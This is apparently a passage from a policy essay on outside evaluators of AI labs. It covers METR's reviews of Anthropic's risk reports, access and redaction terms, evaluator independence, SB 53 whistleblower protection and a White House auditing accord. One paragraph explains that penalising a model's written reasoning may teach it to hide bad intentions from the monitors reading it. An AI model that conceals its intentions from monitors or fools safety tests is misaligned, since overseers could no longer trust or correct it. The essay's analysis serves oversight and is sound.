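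Outsiders can also lead a lab to correct a safety assumption by asking about it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a list of statements that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. A developer who penalises a model for what it writes there may teach it to hide those intentions. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

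METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would give the same ones. This is a good way to separate what staff believe from what the company says. But by the time of publication, METR had managed only one interview, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies there.

What an evaluator can contribute depends on its contract, and METR's terms have changed several times.

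| Engagement | What METR could see | What a company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, the internal review, written answers, one interview | Review it before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit the report |
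| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Research speed-up, 5 November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Redact within narrow categories agreed in advance, but not veto |

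The four companies in the pilot were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote each company a private report before the public one. The terms of the misalignment review come from Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected the terms of later engagements to differ.

The misalignment review had the harshest terms, since Anthropic could have vetoed it outright, yet Anthropic removed nothing from it. It had also removed nothing from the 2025 review. METR disclosed that, in the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had seen far more by then, so Anthropic had more to protect, whereas an evaluator with shallow access can easily publish everything it knows.

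METR did win one protection that a lab can easily grant. In November it had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can then at least tell whether the argument is complete. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 also omitted some material, including details of the company's answers to a similar checklist and longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, said that none of these omissions affected the report's conclusions.

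Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a newer arrangement that goes further, giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can redact categories that include customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. These categories are narrower than the terms of the November assessment, which METR had begun in August. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

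The encouragement to talk matters more than the laptops. Korbak said he lost his job at OpenAI over how he had communicated with METR. An Anthropic employee with a doubt now has the company's written approval to take it to someone outside the chain of command. This directly addresses the problem of employees staying silent, provided that Anthropic keeps the policy after the first conversation that embarrasses it.

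Evaluators who work in the lab's offices and eat lunch with the staff every day will hear more, but they may also come to like the staff, pick up their assumptions and find it harder to write something damaging. METR could limit this risk by rotating the six evaluators, or by having colleagues who have never worked there review their conclusions.

### Evaluators from the same community

Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. The companies do give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which labs sell access to their models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the tokens Anthropic provided for the November assessment mostly to analyse data.

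Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with an unqualified no. Gyges considers METR's acceptance of tokens from the labs much like accepting money, because tokens are what the labs sell. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement when it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

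Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Gyges admits having no proof for a suspicion about where one of METR's grants came from. METR is also more financially secure after raising around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand losing one lab's goodwill. But it can't buy access to a lab that has shut it out, and the point about power is hard to answer.

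Conflict-of-interest rules can help when an evaluator might go easy on friends at the lab, but they do nothing about a blind spot that the evaluator and the lab share.

METR's published work gives little sign of excessive gentleness. In its review of the February report, for example, METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

Shared belief is harder to rule out. In four reviews from October 2025 to November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low or very low. One would expect that agreement if the risk was low, but also if METR and Anthropic had the same blind spot. In two of the four reviews, METR drew some of its confidence from the model's record after release. It wrote in March 2026 that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such evidence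 doesn't depend on what anyone in the AI safety community believes, but it isn't available before release.

Suppose that 10% of a lab's claims of low risk are wrong, and that evaluators never dispute a correct one. If an evaluator catches half of the wrong claims, a claim that the evaluator accepts has a 5.3% chance of being wrong. If the evaluator shares many of the lab's assumptions and so catches only a quarter, the chance is 7.7%. An evaluator who shares all of the lab's assumptions catches none of the wrong claims, so the chance stays at 10%, however honest and thorough the review.

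The obvious response to a close-knit culture is to bring in outsiders. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. A large consulting firm presumably shares fewer of the AI safety community's assumptions, though it may know less about how a model could fool a test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

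Another response is to publish the evidence, so that a lab doesn't have to choose its critics in advance. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should share as much of the data behind their conclusions as they can. Scientists outside the industry, who come from a different culture and gain less from speed, could then form their own views. They could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to hire friendly ones without being criticized for it. Cotra works at METR, so she is partly arguing for exposing her own employer to criticism.

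Anthropic's redactions limit how much outsiders can check. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to the company about them in November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and repeated its earlier reasons for the redactions. Those reasons may well be good, but people outside both Anthropic and METR are best placed to notice an assumption the two share, and they can't see the redacted evidence.

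### Legal protection for people who speak

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it bars them from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, and from adopting rules or contracts that prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

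Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They have to give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. At least in court, this reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

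SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps that matter for the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who might notice a flaw. It doesn't include outside evaluators among the people they may report to, so it would not by itself protect a researcher who took a worry to METR. And someone who thinks a test proves nothing may have trouble pointing to a specific danger, because her complaint is that nobody knows whether one exists. She would have a stronger case if the company had departed from its own published safety framework or misled the public about a catastrophic risk, since the act forbids both.

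An employee who reports a danger this way may still damage her career, and the law can't make anyone notice a flaw. But the law makes it riskier for a company to fire someone for giving a specific warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

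If the companies keep to these dates, six of them will have both an internal team and an outside auditor. Most of the arrangements above provide both at only one or two labs. An auditor from a different profession could question beliefs that a lab's staff share, and a permanent safety team could make it easier for staff to speak up. Either would help a dissenter who has been overruled only if it could delay a release. NASA created a safety office after the Challenger disaster but did not give it the authority that investigators had proposed.

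Companies normally pay the auditors they hire, and METR avoids such payments to protect its independence. The companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards arrive, so in the first contracts they and the auditors may have to decide for themselves what an auditor can see, what it can publish, and who can dismiss it.
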